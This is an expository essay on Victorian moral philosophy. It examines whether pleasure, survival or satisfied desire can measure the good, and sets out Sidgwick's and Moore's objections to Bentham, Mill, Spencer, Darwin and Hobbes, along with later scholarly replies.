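# Can pleasure, survival or satisfied desire measure the good? Sidgwick's and Moore's objections and the replies

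## Three measures of the good in the 1870s: pleasure, survival and satisfied desire

In moral philosophy, a theory of the good is an account of what is worth having for its own sake. Henry Sidgwick, in *The Methods of Ethics* (1874; philosophers now usually cite the seventh edition, of 1907), distinguished ends, "the Good", from rules of conduct, "the Right". He remarked that modern Europeans commonly treat moral rules as absolute without supposing that a person's whole good lies in obeying them. So someone who knows all the rules still has to ask what a good life contains.

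Three measures of the good were current in Britain by the end of the 1870s: pleasure, survival and satisfied desire. On the first view, a life is good so far as it is pleasant. On the second, conduct is good so far as it preserves life and carries it to a more evolved form. On the third, good is whatever people desire, and things go well for them so far as they get it. Sidgwick and his student G. E. Moore, whose *Principia Ethica* came out in 1903, wrote the objections to these measures that philosophers still argue over. Both relied on two distinctions that their opponents often missed.

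### Ends and means

Suppose a woman buys a concert ticket. The ticket is worth having only because it gets her into the hall, so it is good as a means. She wants to hear the music for its own sake, so she takes hearing it to be good as an end. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moore's Moral Philosophy* (2005), Victorian writers also called this kind of goodness "intrinsic" or "ultimate". "Ultimate good" is the most convenient name for what is good apart from anything it leads to. One thing can be good in both ways, since the concert may also put her in a better temper for work the next morning.

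Nobody in this debate denies that tickets, medicines and money are good as means. The disagreement is about where the chain of "what for?" questions stops. A hedonist (someone who thinks pleasure is the only ultimate good) would tell the concert-goer that she stopped one step early, because the music was itself a means and her enjoyment of it was the ultimate good. Sidgwick described a more sweeping version, which he said was widely held, that whenever we judge anything good we are thinking of it as a means to pleasure, whether or not we mention pleasure.

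### Three ways to read "pleasure is good"

That last view is partly about words and partly about what is worth having, and these parts need to be separated. Someone who says "pleasure is good" could be making any of at least three claims.

The statement that pleasure is the good can be a claim about *meaning*, that "good" and "pleasant" are two words for one idea. If so, a person who called an evening pleasant but not good would be contradicting himself, as if he had called a man a married bachelor. We test this claim by reflecting on what people have in mind when they use the word "good", not by asking what makes lives go well.

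"Pleasure is the good" can be a claim about the *constituent* of the good, meaning that ultimately good things consist in pleasure. In the strong form that matters here, only pleasure is good as an end. Someone can accept this and still think that "pleasure" and "good" differ in meaning, just as someone can believe that the piano is the only valuable thing in the house without thinking that "valuable" means "piano". To test the claim, we can consider rival candidates, such as knowledge, virtue or friendship, and judge whether any of them would be worth having with no pleasure in it.

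It can also be a claim about a *criterion*, meaning that pleasure is a reliable sign of good. Doctors treat a high temperature as a sign of infection. The two go together often enough for a thermometer to be useful, even though the temperature is not the infection and the word "infection" does not mean "high temperature". Checking whether a sign is reliable requires some other way of recognising what it indicates, so anyone who uses pleasure merely as a criterion needs a separate account of what the good is.

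The meaning claim is the strongest of the three and the criterion claim the weakest. If "good" meant "pleasant", only pleasant things would be good, and if only pleasure is ultimately good, the amount of pleasure is an ideal sign of how good something is. Refuting a stronger claim does not refute a weaker one. Even if "good" does not mean "pleasant", pleasure may still be the only thing worth having for itself, and even if other things are also worth having for themselves, pleasure may still be a useful sign of goodness. But showing that pleasure and goodness regularly diverge would refute all three claims. "The more evolved is good" and "what we desire is good" can be read in the same three ways, so it is easy to win an argument about one claim and wrongly treat it as settling another.

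### Pleasure: Bentham and Mill

Jeremy Bentham, the English legal reformer, had his main work on the subject, *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation*, printed in 1780 and published in 1789. In the chapter on motives, he calls pleasure the only good and pain the only evil, "or else the words good and evil have no meaning". The first part is a claim about what the good consists of, and the last clause is at least close to a claim about what the words mean. Bentham does not seem to have distinguished the two. When he defines utility, he lists "benefit, advantage, pleasure, good, or happiness" and says that in the present case these all come to the same thing.

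The proposal offers a definite measure. In the opening chapter of the *Introduction*, Bentham says that a thing promotes a person's interest when it adds to the sum total of his pleasures or reduces the sum total of his pains. The interest of a community is the sum of its members' interests, since he regards a community as a "fictitious body" made up only of its members. An action or a law conforms to the principle of utility when it tends to add more to that total than it takes away. Every sort of pleasure counts, and Bentham concludes that no motive is bad in itself, because every motive is at bottom the prospect of some pleasure or of escape from some pain. Even the pleasure a cruel man takes in his cruelty is, considered alone, a good, and the cruelty is bad because of its effects. Bentham thought a direct proof of the principle both impossible and needless, because a principle that people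 use to prove everything else cannot itself be proved.

Bentham opens the book by writing that nature has put mankind under "two sovereign masters, pain and pleasure", which alone set the standard for what we ought to do and also settle what we shall in fact do. The claim about what we ought to do rests on *ethical hedonism*, a theory of value on which pleasure is the only ultimate good and pain the only ultimate evil. The claim about what we shall do is *psychological hedonism*, a theory of human motivation that observation could in principle refute. It holds that people only ever desire pleasure (or the avoidance of pain, which hedonists count with it).

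The claim that people desire only pleasure does not imply that pleasure is good, since people might by nature pursue only pleasure even if it were not worth having. Nor does the claim that only pleasure is good imply that people desire nothing else, since they might still want things like revenge and fame for their own sake. The two claims are also hard to combine, because if each of us can desire only our own pleasure, there seems little use in telling us to aim at everyone's.

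John Stuart Mill, who inherited Bentham's theory and tried to make it more humane, stated the ethical doctrine in the chapter of *Utilitarianism* titled *What Utilitarianism Is*, where he wrote that "pleasure, and freedom from pain, are the only things desirable as ends". He thought other things were desirable only for the pleasure in them or as a means to pleasure. Mill needed the psychological doctrine too, because the proof he offered for the ethical one required him to show that people never desire anything except happiness, as he admitted in a later chapter. He also admitted that people seem to desire other things, such as virtue.

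In his article *Pleasure and Desire* (1872), Sidgwick separates the hedonism that concerns everyone's happiness from the egoistic ideas that accompany it in Bentham and Mill. In the *Methods*, Sidgwick (1907) rejects psychological hedonism as contrary to experience, if "pleasure" means agreeable feeling. He finds impulses at every level, from bodily appetite up, that aim at something other than our own feelings and sometimes conflict with the desire for pleasure. He adds that a person with no such impulses would get less pleasure. For example, someone who never felt a disinterested wish for another's happiness would miss the pleasures of affection, which depend on that wish. His chapter on the subject drew much criticism, notably from the psychologist Alexander Bain. In the 1877 supplement to his first edition, Sidgwick reported that he still held his opinion on the psychology but had changed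 his mind about how it bears on ethics.

Ethical hedonism also leaves open whose pleasure a person should pursue. Sidgwick distinguished an egoistic version, in which each person's rational end is their own greatest happiness, from a universalistic version, or utilitarianism, in which it is the happiness of all. The objections in this debate mostly concern what the two versions share.

### Survival: Spencer

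Herbert Spencer, an English philosopher who tried to bring biology, psychology and sociology under a single theory of evolution, published *The Data of Ethics* in 1879. He begins the argument of its third chapter, *Good and Bad Conduct*, with examples from outside ethics. A good knife cuts, a good gun carries far and true, and a bad umbrella lets in the rain. A stroke at billiards is good when the player fits the movement to the requirements of the shot. Spencer argues that in all these cases "good" means well adapted to an end.

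Spencer then applies this to conduct, which he says serves three kinds of ends: keeping ourselves alive, rearing children, and helping other people to live fully (or at least not hindering them). We ordinarily praise and blame people by the same three ends. We tell a man that he should not have crossed in front of the traffic, we talk of good and bad nursing, and we save our warmest use of "good" for the person who helps the sick back to health. According to the account of evolution in Spencer's previous chapter, conduct also serves these ends better as it evolves. At the limit, life is as great as it can be "both in length and breadth", for the individual, for offspring and for fellow men together. He concludes that the conduct we call good is the relatively more evolved conduct, and that the best conduct serves all three ends at once.

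Showing that an act is well adapted to prolonging life leaves open whether life is worth prolonging, just as calling a knife good leaves open whether cutting is worth doing. Spencer raises this question himself, noting that a pessimist who thinks existence a misfortune should blame whatever prolongs it. But he argues that optimists and pessimists both assume that life is good or bad according to whether it brings a surplus of agreeable feeling. He concludes that conduct that preserves life is good only if life is pleasant on balance, and that "the good is universally the pleasurable".

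To support this, he imagines the facts reversed. He asks whether we would still condemn assault if gashes and bruises felt agreeable and left people stronger, and whether we would still praise nursing the sick if it always made their pain worse. He compares moralists who think some conduct good regardless of its effects on happiness to a miser, who first wants money for what it buys and ends up wanting it for its own sake. In his summary of the chapter, he says that "pleasure somewhere, at some time, to some being or beings" is an inseparable part of every moral aim.

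This makes Spencer an awkward representative of the survival measure, since he held that the ultimate good is pleasure, not the preservation of life. Degree of evolution could then serve at most as a criterion of good conduct, and only if more evolved conduct brings more pleasure, which Spencer defended with a separate biological argument. But he also writes as though "good" and "more evolved" named the same conduct, and a reader who forgets the condition about pleasure will find a simpler doctrine in which survival itself is the standard. *Evolutionary ethics* is the usual name for views on which the course of evolution, or the preservation of life, shows what is good, and it covers both the cautious doctrine and the simple one.

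### Desire: Hobbes

Sidgwick went back to *Leviathan* (1651), by Thomas Hobbes (1588–1679), for the desire measure. In his chapter on the passions, Hobbes treats desire as a small beginning of physical motion towards the thing that causes it, and aversion as the corresponding motion away. A man "for his part calleth good" whatever he desires, and calls evil whatever he hates. Hobbes adds that bodies change continually, so the same thing will not always arouse the same desire even in one man, and there is hardly any object that all men would agree in desiring. Good is therefore always good *to* someone, "there being nothing simply and absolutely so". When people need a common rule, they cannot find one in the objects themselves and must get it from whoever represents the state, or from an arbitrator they have agreed to obey.

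Read strictly, this is a claim about what people mean by "good". It becomes a measure of the good only if one adds either that people are right to call what they desire good, or that there is nothing further for them to be right about. Hobbes adds the second. He also holds that pleasure, the "appearance or sense of good", accompanies desire, but on his view a thing is good to a person because that person desires it.

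This definition was still taken seriously two centuries later. Sidgwick attributes it to "Hobbes, and many since Hobbes", and he narrows it in two ways before examining it. He considers only what a man desires for its own sake, since otherwise any tool or ticket the man wanted would count as an ultimate good. He also leaves out what the man wants for other people out of kindness, because the question is what the man's own good is.

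The three measures often agree, which is one reason it took so long to tell them apart, but they can conflict. Suppose the concert-goer has pneumonia, insists on going anyway, and finds the playing dreary. The evening had some good in it by the desire measure, because she got what she wanted, at least until she stopped wanting it. It had very little by the pleasure measure, because she didn't enjoy it, and it was bad by the survival measure, because going made her sicker.

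### Sidgwick and Moore

Sidgwick (1838–1900) spent his working life at Cambridge, where he was Knightbridge Professor of Moral Philosophy from 1883. In 1869 he resigned his fellowship at Trinity College because he could no longer honestly subscribe to the articles of the Church of England, and he said later that much of the thinking in the *Methods* went back to his struggle over that decision. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Henry Sidgwick*, his stated aim was knowledge more than practical guidance, and he wanted to lay out the methods of reasoning implicit in ordinary morality and find where they conflict. He was a patient and fair-minded writer who revised his work, and in one preface he says that studying the theory of evolution had led him to attach somewhat more importance to it than before.

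According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most of what *Principia Ethica* says about the nature of goodness was already in Sidgwick and others, and the book had a disproportionate influence because Moore presented it so forcefully. He put far more weight than Sidgwick had on the errors he found in earlier moralists, and he thought these errors spoiled most of the moral philosophy before him.

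Sidgwick and his student Moore both criticized Bentham, Mill and Spencer, but they disagreed about what is ultimately good. Sidgwick denied that "good" means "pleasant" and that people desire only pleasure, but he still concluded that happiness, by which he meant a surplus of pleasure over pain, is the only thing good as an end. Moore agreed that "good" does not mean "pleasant", and he exempted Sidgwick from the mistake about the word that he charged against Bentham and Spencer, but he rejected Sidgwick's hedonism. He held that the chief goods were the appreciation of beauty and the love of other people, and he did not think their value was only the value of the pleasure in them.

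## Sidgwick on the meaning of "good": neither the pleasant nor the desired

Spencer began his account of good conduct with knives, guns and umbrellas, which are good when they do their job well. In the *Methods* chapter *Good*, Sidgwick allows that if these were the only cases, "good" could mean fit for producing some effect, without reference to human desire. But we also call some ends good in themselves, and he wants a meaning that covers both uses. He also wants it to allow comparison, because judging an action good, unlike judging it right, does not settle whether we ought to prefer it to other good things.

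### Good and pleasant

If calling a thing good always meant thinking of it as a source of pleasure, comparing goods would mean comparing amounts of pleasure, and hedonism would follow from the meaning of "good". Sidgwick admits that this view looks plausible at first, because good dinners, wines, poems, pictures and music do give pleasure, and we find it hard to think of their goodness apart from the pleasure.

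His first doubt is that only a particular kind of pleasure seems to count. We do not call a wine good solely because it is wholesome, or a poem good because of its moral lessons. The wine example is imperfect, since health is more a benefit than a pleasure. Nakano-Okuno (2011) gives a clearer example in *Sidgwick and Contemporary Utilitarianism*. A painting may delight its seller by selling for an enormous price, but that delight does not make it a good painting. Sidgwick thinks conduct may be similar. The goodness of an honest act may correspond to a disinterested spectator's satisfaction in contemplating it, and not to all the pleasure the act later causes. If so, we cannot treat common opinions about virtue as estimates of total pleasure.

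He also notes that each of us is the final judge of our own pleasure, at least among pleasures we have had. Nobody can correct a man who reports that he enjoyed a cheap wine more than a fine one, but he may be wrong if he says that the cheap wine is *better*, because "good" assumes a standard valid for everyone, which people of good taste approximately represent. These people do not always enjoy themselves most. A connoisseur whose palate is worn out can still rank wines, and a newcomer with fresh feelings may enjoy an inferior bottle more than the expert enjoys the best.

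A hedonist could answer both points by saying that a good wine is one that tends to give a certain pleasure to a trained and unjaded palate, and that the old connoisseur recognises this tendency without feeling the pleasure. The examples do not rule this out, but they do support Sidgwick's more modest conclusion that the goodness we see in a thing need not vary with the amount of pleasure it gives.

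Sidgwick's argument about the noun "good" is shorter and goes further. If "the good" just meant "pleasure", then "pleasure is the good" would mean that pleasure is pleasure, which nobody denies. But hedonists put the sentence forward as a significant claim, and their opponents reject it. So hedonists themselves must mean different things by the two terms, even if the terms apply to exactly the same things. Sidgwick sees no sign that the adjective differs from the noun in any relevant way.

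A hedonist could avoid this objection by accepting, as Bentham nearly does, that hedonism is only a definition. But he could then tell people who used the words differently only that they weren't using them his way. Hurka (2003), in *Moore in the Middle*, notes that Sidgwick considered reading Bentham and Spencer like this but dropped the idea because it made their position untenable. Moore was less charitable, and he used the same kind of argument against every attempt to define "good". Sidgwick's version refutes only the claim about what "good" means, so it doesn't affect his own hedonism.

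### From what we desire to what we would desire

Sidgwick then turns to Hobbes's definition of good as the object of desire. The obvious objection is that people often want what they know is bad for them. Sidgwick's examples are a man who drinks champagne that is sure to disagree with him and a man who takes revenge when he knows his true interest lies in reconciliation.

He thinks a follower of Hobbes can explain these cases by distinguishing the champagne from the sickness that follows. When the sickness comes, the man will hate it more than he wanted the drink. The man foresaw the sickness but did not feel it in advance, so foreseeing it did too little to weaken his desire. The champagne itself may still have been good, and the evening bad because of the sickness.

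Sidgwick then sets the consequences aside and considers only the thing the man wants. This too may disappoint him. It may be a "Dead Sea apple", the fruit of legend that looks ripe but turns to ashes in the mouth. More often it is partly what he expected, and sometimes he knows even as he gives in to the desire that it will not be as good as it looks. Since we think of goods as greater and lesser, and are so often disappointed, Sidgwick concludes that the strength of our desire for an object does not measure how good it is, and that what we desire is only "apparent good".

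Desire can also be too weak. A prudent man tries to stop wanting things he cannot get by his own efforts, such as fine weather, perfect health, great wealth or fame. If he succeeds, he wants perfect health less, but he does not think it any less good.

To fix both problems, Sidgwick replaces what a person desires with the "desirable", meaning what the person *would* desire if they thought they could attain it by voluntary action and could perfectly forecast what having it would be like. The forecast rules out the Dead Sea apple, and the assumption that the thing is attainable lets the prudent man's health count as desirable. The forecast must also be "emotional as well as intellectual", presumably because a person can know a fact, as the champagne drinker did, without it affecting his desires as the experience would.

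Sidgwick adds that the strength of this hypothetical desire would be proportional to how desirable the thing is. Nakano-Okuno points out that he never takes the strength of the desire as the measure of the good. A standard for comparing goods has to be one that all rational beings would accept, and how strongly one person would desire something, even under ideal conditions, does not provide one. Sidgwick leaves the standard unsettled in this chapter.

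The perfect forecast covers only the state of having what one wants. A champagne drinker who had it would correctly expect the champagne to be delicious and would still want it, though drinking it might be bad for him on the whole. To find a person's "good on the whole", we must consider everything that comes with the choice or follows from it. Sidgwick also says that we must now consider only desires that lead to action, since a man can still find a thing desirable while judging it imprudent to pursue. The natural proposal is that my good on the whole is what I would desire and seek if I foresaw all the consequences of seeking it and fully imagined them when I chose.

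Sidgwick says that this is still not enough. A choice can change the person who makes it, so a man's lack of regret does not fully prove that he acted for his good. Sidgwick says that one of the worst effects of some conduct is that it changes what people tend to desire, so that they want their lesser good more than their greater. A man may live until his death "the life of a contented pig, when he might have been something better", and we think it all the worse for him that he is never roused from it. Nakano-Okuno imagines a scholar who takes to drink and ends up wanting neither an academic life nor even a healthy one. He has no regrets, because drinking has destroyed the desires that would have made him regret it.

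Sidgwick therefore revises the definition again. A man's future good on the whole is what he would *now* desire and seek if he accurately foresaw, and fully imagined, all the consequences of every course open to him. Sidgwick does not explain how this meets the objection, but it seems to do so through two changes. The man now considers every option, so he pictures the scholar's life as well as the drunkard's. He also judges them by the desires he has today, before drinking has altered them.

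The definition still leaves some gaps. A man who is already content to live like a pig has only a pig's desires to judge by, unless imagining the alternatives would change them. Sidgwick also says that an equal regard for all the moments of one's conscious life is essential to rational conduct, but as Nakano-Okuno observes, the definition allows a person to take his future good into account and still give it less weight than his present good.

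### Desires in harmony with reason

Sidgwick calls the result a "hypothetical composition of impulsive forces", as though desires were forces on a body and a man's good lay in the direction they would together move him. He finds it somewhat paradoxical to say that we commonly mean anything so elaborate by "good". Still, he cannot deny that this is an intelligible and admissible interpretation, which makes a vague idea precise. He also thinks that people who reflect on their experience come to have a calm desire for their good, conceived roughly in this way.

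The good so defined is in one sense an ideal, since people do not always desire it or aim at it. But Sidgwick emphasises that the definition is entirely factual and contains no judgment of value or "dictate of reason". It states what somebody would want under certain conditions, just as a chemist might state the temperature at which a liquid would boil.

Sidgwick therefore thinks it closer to common sense to say, with the eighteenth-century moralist and bishop Joseph Butler, that the calm desire for one's good on the whole has authority over other desires. Elsewhere in the *Methods*, he describes how appetite prompts us to indulgences that we judge imprudent, and anger to acts that we disapprove of as unjust or unkind. Sometimes we resist and sometimes we give in. If desires are only forces, then when a man gives in to his appetite, we can say that it was stronger but not that it ought to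 have yielded, even though he himself thought so at the time.

The same conflict arises for someone who cares only about himself. Kant denied that a man can have a duty to promote his own happiness, because he inevitably wills it. Sidgwick replies that even if everyone always aims at their own happiness, they may not always do what they believe will bring them the most of it. Nakano-Okuno explains the view of reason behind this reply. If reason only supplied facts and pointed out means, we would act on whichever impulse was strongest once we knew the facts. But we think it irrational to adopt an end and refuse to take the steps we know it requires, or to break a resolution in a fit of passion without having given it up.

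So Sidgwick defines my ultimate good on the whole as "what I should practically desire if my desires were in harmony with reason", assuming that only my own existence matters. In Victorian English "I should" often meant "I would", so this can still be a statement about a hypothetical desire, like the definition it replaces. But the old condition, foreseeing every consequence, can be explained without evaluative words, while explaining the new one requires saying something about which desires are reasonable.

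Sidgwick leaves the command of reason "implicit and latent" in this definition because we can call something good without yet telling anyone to pursue it. The good thing may be out of reach, or something better may be available. Good conduct, unlike right conduct, is often beyond our power. No effort of will can immediately produce certain excellences of behaviour, and when we admire them in someone else we may feel only a vague wish to be like that person.

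So far this defines only what is good *for me*, because it assumes that I consider my own existence alone. For Sidgwick, good without qualification, or ultimate good on the whole, is what I would desire and seek as a rational being if I instead had "an equal concern for all existence". Suppose a landowner could divert a stream to water his garden and leave the village below without water. If he considered only his own existence, his desire for the water might be reasonable. He would lose that desire if he cared about the villagers as much as about himself. Sidgwick thinks that we take this point of view whenever we judge a kind of conduct good in itself, apart from its consequences.

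Nakano-Okuno notes that equal concern for everyone does not by itself mean giving equal weight to each being's good, or adding the goods up. Sidgwick's definition also does not require anyone to have this concern. The philosopher David Phillips argues that, on Sidgwick's account, a rational being ought by definition to aim at good in general, because to call something good is just to say that there is reason to aim at it. Shaver, in *Utilitarianism and Egoism in Sidgwickian Ethics*, replies that this leaves out the assumption of equal concern. Reading "should" as "ought", he takes the claim to be that I ought to aim at what I ought to desire *on the assumption that I have an equal concern for all existence*. An egoist can agree that something fits that description without being interested in it. In a footnote to the chapter, Sidgwick says he wants to avoid prejudging whether it is ever reasonable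 to sacrifice one's own good for the greater good of others.

### Does good reduce to facts about desire?

Many later readers have taken Sidgwick's definition in terms of foresight as his final view. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls wrote that Sidgwick identifies a person's good with what he would now desire if he accurately foresaw and fully imagined the consequences of every course open to him. Others followed Rawls, and the idea became a starting point for modern informed-desire accounts, on which a person's good is what they would want if fully informed. In a 1997 article, *Sidgwick's False Friends*, Shaver objected that Sidgwick criticises this definition almost immediately after stating it. Sobel (1997), whom Shaver had named among those who misread Sidgwick, reviewed the article and defended the definition itself.

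The issue is whether facts about desire are all there is to a person's good. If the definition in terms of foresight is right, a sufficiently good psychologist could work out what is good for a man without making any value judgments. If the man foresaw everything and still wanted the pig's life, that life would be his good. But if his good is what he would desire if his desires were in harmony with reason, he might be fully informed and still want the wrong thing. Nakano-Okuno quotes a passage in which Sidgwick held that what "ought" and "right" express is "essentially different from all notions representing facts of physical or psychical experience". A good defined by what reason requires would be equally irreducible to such facts.

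According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most scholars read Sidgwick as allowing us to reject some desires as unreasonable, however well informed they are. It credits Roger Crisp with perhaps the best defence of the factual reading, though Crisp concedes that the rival reading is more charitable. The order of the text supports the majority, since Sidgwick introduces the appeal to reason with a "however" and then bases his definition of unqualified good on it. But he says only that this appeal agrees better with common sense, and he has just called the factual definition admissible. He therefore thought the factual definition coherent but did not adopt it, although others have borrowed it from him.

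According to Shaver, Sidgwick moved on because a person could know everything relevant and still, in a weak moment, choose what is plainly not good for them. Sobel objects that a weak-willed person knows which option is best but fails to take it, so the fault lies in their choice, whereas an informed-desire account is based on their preferences. This is a fair defence of such accounts, but less clearly of the one Sidgwick wrote down, which refers to what a man would "desire and seek" and counts only desires that lead to action.

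Sobel also considers whether Sidgwick may have worried that intense desires would outweigh calm ones. He suggests that the account could rely on desires that are stable over time, or on a person's desires about their own desires. That would deal with passing appetites, but the contented pig's desires may be stable, and he may be happy to have them.

Defining good in terms of reason has its own difficulties. Hurka takes Sidgwick to define the good as what one ought to desire. An advantage of this definition is that things nobody can bring about may still be good, since we can wish for them. But "ought" normally implies "can", and we cannot always control our desires. To address this, Sidgwick said in the fourth edition of the *Methods* (1890) that "ought" here has only a wider sense, in which it "merely connotes an ideal or standard". Hurka asks how calling a desire an ideal differs from calling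 it good. If it does not, the definition is circular, and Moore's alternative of leaving "good" undefined becomes more attractive.

In *Sidgwick's Minimal Metaethics*, Shaver defends Sidgwick's version of the view that value does not reduce to natural facts. One objection he answers concerns how an irreducible truth about value could move anyone to act. Another concerns why two things alike in every natural respect must also be alike in value.

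Two of Sidgwick's contemporaries, the idealist philosophers T. H. Green and F. H. Bradley, turned his argument about tautology against him. Shaver (2016) sets out their charge in *Sidgwick on Pleasure*. Sidgwick sometimes describes pleasure as desirable consciousness, and he takes both "desirable" and "good" to mean what ought to be desired. So his claim that pleasure is good seems to mean that consciousness that ought to be desired ought to be desired. Sidgwick replied that the claim that pleasure is the *only* good is still not a tautology, because it rules out all other goods.

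Shaver thinks Sidgwick had a better answer in his more careful definition of pleasure, as feeling that the person having it *apprehends* as desirable. This leaves open whether the feeling really is desirable. The ancient Stoics, as Sidgwick understood them, agreed that pleasure appears desirable when we feel it but held that this appearance is an illusion.

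## Sidgwick against survival as the measure

Sidgwick's appeal to desires in harmony with reason does not settle what a reasonable person would desire, and some of his contemporaries hoped biology could help answer that question. In the preface to *The Data of Ethics*, Spencer wrote that moral rules were losing the authority given by their supposed sacred origin, and he feared that the old system would decay before a fitter one had developed. A standard based on the facts of life and evolution would not depend on divine command for its authority.

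### Following nature

Sidgwick did not think that facts about nature could supply a standard by themselves. In an early chapter of the *Methods*, he examines the advice to live according to nature. In one sense every impulse is natural, so the advice is useless until someone explains which impulses count. People have usually taken "natural" to mean common, or original, or not produced by human will. But people admire the love of knowledge and enthusiastic philanthropy, which are rarer than many lower impulses and appeared later in history. Society and deliberate training have also produced many of the impulses that support morality. Studying the body helps little. We can infer from our digestive system that we are meant to eat, but not how much or in what manner, which is what we usually want to know.

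Sidgwick thinks the theory of evolution doesn't resolve the difficulty. Living things may gradually acquire more of some characteristic, such as complexity, but he calls it absurd to conclude that this characteristic is the ultimate good and that we should spend our lives hurrying along "an inevitable future". We may all hope the future will be better than the present, but its inevitability is no reason to think it will be.

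In *The Theory of Evolution in its Application to Practice*, published in the first issue of *Mind*, Sidgwick (1876) argued that the origin of our moral beliefs does not settle whether they are true. If the moral sense evolved from simpler feelings, so did all the conflicting principles people have held, and their shared origin cannot show which are correct. He also denied that this origin gives us a reason to distrust morality altogether, because every human faculty developed over a long time, including those we use to establish the theory of evolution. Higher mathematics developed later than the moral sense, yet it is among our most secure knowledge.

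Sidgwick made the same point about *The Data of Ethics* in *Mr. Spencer's ethical system* (1880), but he granted that Spencer was not trying to defend current morality. Spencer thought current morality one-sided and expected a truer one to replace it. After Sidgwick's death, E. E. Constance Jones edited his lectures on Spencer's ethics in *Lectures on the Ethics of T. H. Green, Herbert Spencer, and J. Martineau* (1902).

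### Darwin's "general good"

Spencer did not always repeat his condition that life must be pleasant. *Critical notice of H. Spencer's Justice* (Sidgwick, 1892) discusses a later book in which Spencer described the ultimate end of all conduct, human and animal, as the greatest length, breadth and completeness of life. Charles Darwin stated the survival measure most clearly. In *The Descent of Man* (1871), he defined the general good as the rearing of the greatest number of individuals in full health and vigour, with all their faculties perfect, under the conditions in which they live. He explicitly offered this standard in place of general happiness.

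In his 1876 essay, Sidgwick put the clause about perfect faculties in brackets because "perfect" presupposes some standard of what is good. If that standard differs from the one in the definition, the definition is faulty, and if it is the same, the clause adds nothing. Without the clause, a creature's condition is good only because it tends to preserve the creature or its kind.

If survival were the measure of good, Sidgwick reasoned, two equally numerous species would at first sight be equally good. Older species would seem better than younger ones because we have more evidence that they can survive, so the horseshoe crab would seem better than us. Among human beings, high fertility would count for more than the finest moral and intellectual gifts. Sidgwick thought this too paradoxical to accept, since when we call one form of life higher than another, we mean more than that it is better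 at surviving.

A Darwinian could reply that our ideas about higher and lower life are prejudices that a scientific definition should correct. Sidgwick gives an argument in the *Methods* that does not rely on those ideas.

### From living bodies to conscious life

In the chapter *Ultimate Good*, Sidgwick asks what could make human life worth having for its own sake. He begins with bodily processes such as nutrition, movement and rest. These keep us alive, so they are good as means. But when he considers them merely as complex movements of particles of matter, he cannot call them good or bad. He cannot see why a rational being should ultimately aim for the particles to move one way rather than another, or to keep moving for longer. He concludes that any ultimately desirable quality of human life must belong to consciousness.

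For example, machines may keep a permanently unconscious patient's heart beating for another day or another ten years. The difference may matter a great deal to her family, but it is hard to see what she gains from the extra years.

The argument's other step is that not all conscious life is desirable, since some of it is painful. Sidgwick uses this against a view he attributes to "influential writers", that calling an organism's condition good means that it tends to preserve the organism, or the community or race to which it belongs. On that view, "wellbeing" adds only "promise of future being" to "being". He asks us to imagine that all life were as undesirable as parts of his own life had been and, he believed, parts of most people's lives. He would then judge every tendency to preserve life "unmitigatedly bad". In such a world, a hardy and fertile population with a long future would be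 in an excellent condition by Darwin's definition, but its hardiness would only prolong the misery.

Sidgwick did not think the actual world was like this. He says we generally believe that human life contains more happiness than unhappiness on average, and that this is why we regard whatever preserves life as generally good. He also concedes that a fundamentally important part of morality's work is to maintain the habits and sentiments without which a society could not continue in full numbers. But he sees nothing desirable in the mere existence of human organisms, "even if prolonged to eternity". He thinks we value their existence because we suppose that desirable consciousness comes with it, and he takes this consciousness to be the ultimate good. He gives a separate argument later in the chapter that desirable consciousness is pleasure.

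### Someone who values life as such

A botanist who thinks that living things are worth preserving for themselves would regard the burning of a forest on a distant planet as a loss, even if nothing there could feel and nobody would ever visit. Telling her that trees are only complex movements of particles would not change her mind, because she values growth, self-repair and organisation. That description leaves these out, just as a chemical analysis of a letter's ink leaves out what the letter means.

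Sidgwick could restore the fuller description and ask the botanist whether growth and self-repair are worth having where nothing feels anything. He thinks not, and many people would agree with him about the unconscious patient. But the botanist disputes this, so his judgment gives her no independent reason to change hers. Taken as a proof, it would beg the question against her, though Sidgwick only reports what he "cannot conceive" and leaves readers to consult their own judgment. He also moves from the claim that bodily processes have no value in themselves to the claim that all the value of a life must lie in consciousness, which overlooks the possibility that the value belongs to the living, conscious creature as a whole.

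The case in which all life is miserable does not have this weakness. It requires only that universal misery would not become good by lasting longer, and the botanist can agree to that. If she does, she has to give up the claims that survival is the *only* ultimate good and that "good" just means "tending to survive". But she can still hold that life is *one* ultimate good among several, and that life in the miserable world has some value, which the pain far outweighs. Sidgwick rules this out when he calls preserving such life *unmitigatedly* bad, but only his claim about bodily processes could justify that word. So he has a good argument against Darwin's definition, but a much weaker one against someone who counts life as one good among others.

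Someone might instead insist that even wretched life is worth continuing, and point to people who cling to life through terrible pain. But these people often hope to recover, or have someone they want to see again, while in Sidgwick's imaginary world nobody has anything better to hope for. Sidgwick discusses a similar case, a martyr under torture. The martyr may have a duty to suffer for the good of others, and suffering may even be in his interest if happiness awaits him afterwards, but neither makes the hours of torture desirable in themselves.

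Spencer would have accepted the verdict on that world, as his remark about pessimists shows, though Moore later argued that he was inconsistent about this. Spencer disagreed with Sidgwick about whether survival is a reliable criterion of happiness.

### Spencer's argument from natural selection

Spencer thought that natural selection had made pleasure and survival go together. Sidgwick quotes his argument at length in the *Methods* chapter on deductive hedonism. Spencer defines pleasure as a feeling that we try to bring into consciousness and keep there, and pain as a feeling that we try to get rid of and keep out. Cattle that enjoyed eating poisonous weeds and found grass disgusting would therefore seek out what killed them, avoid what fed them, and soon die out. The species that survive must be those in which agreeable feelings have, "on the average", accompanied activities that maintain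 life, and disagreeable feelings have accompanied activities that destroy it. Spencer adds that the species whose feelings best matched the effects of their activities on survival would survive in the greatest numbers and for longest, so the match should keep improving.

If this is right, a person who wants to be happy need not estimate future pleasures and pains. He can aim to preserve his life and expect pleasure to follow. Sidgwick accepts that Spencer's deduction may be useful for some purposes, but thinks it cannot support this advice.

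Sidgwick notes that the connection between pleasure and beneficial action holds only "on the average". Enjoying what harms you is a disadvantage, but a species with some harmful pleasures can survive if it has compensating advantages. Spencer had also admitted that civilisation has caused a "deep and involved derangement" of the natural connection. Sidgwick thinks this admission is enough to defeat the proposal, because civilised people notoriously enjoy unhealthy things and find the rules of health irksome.

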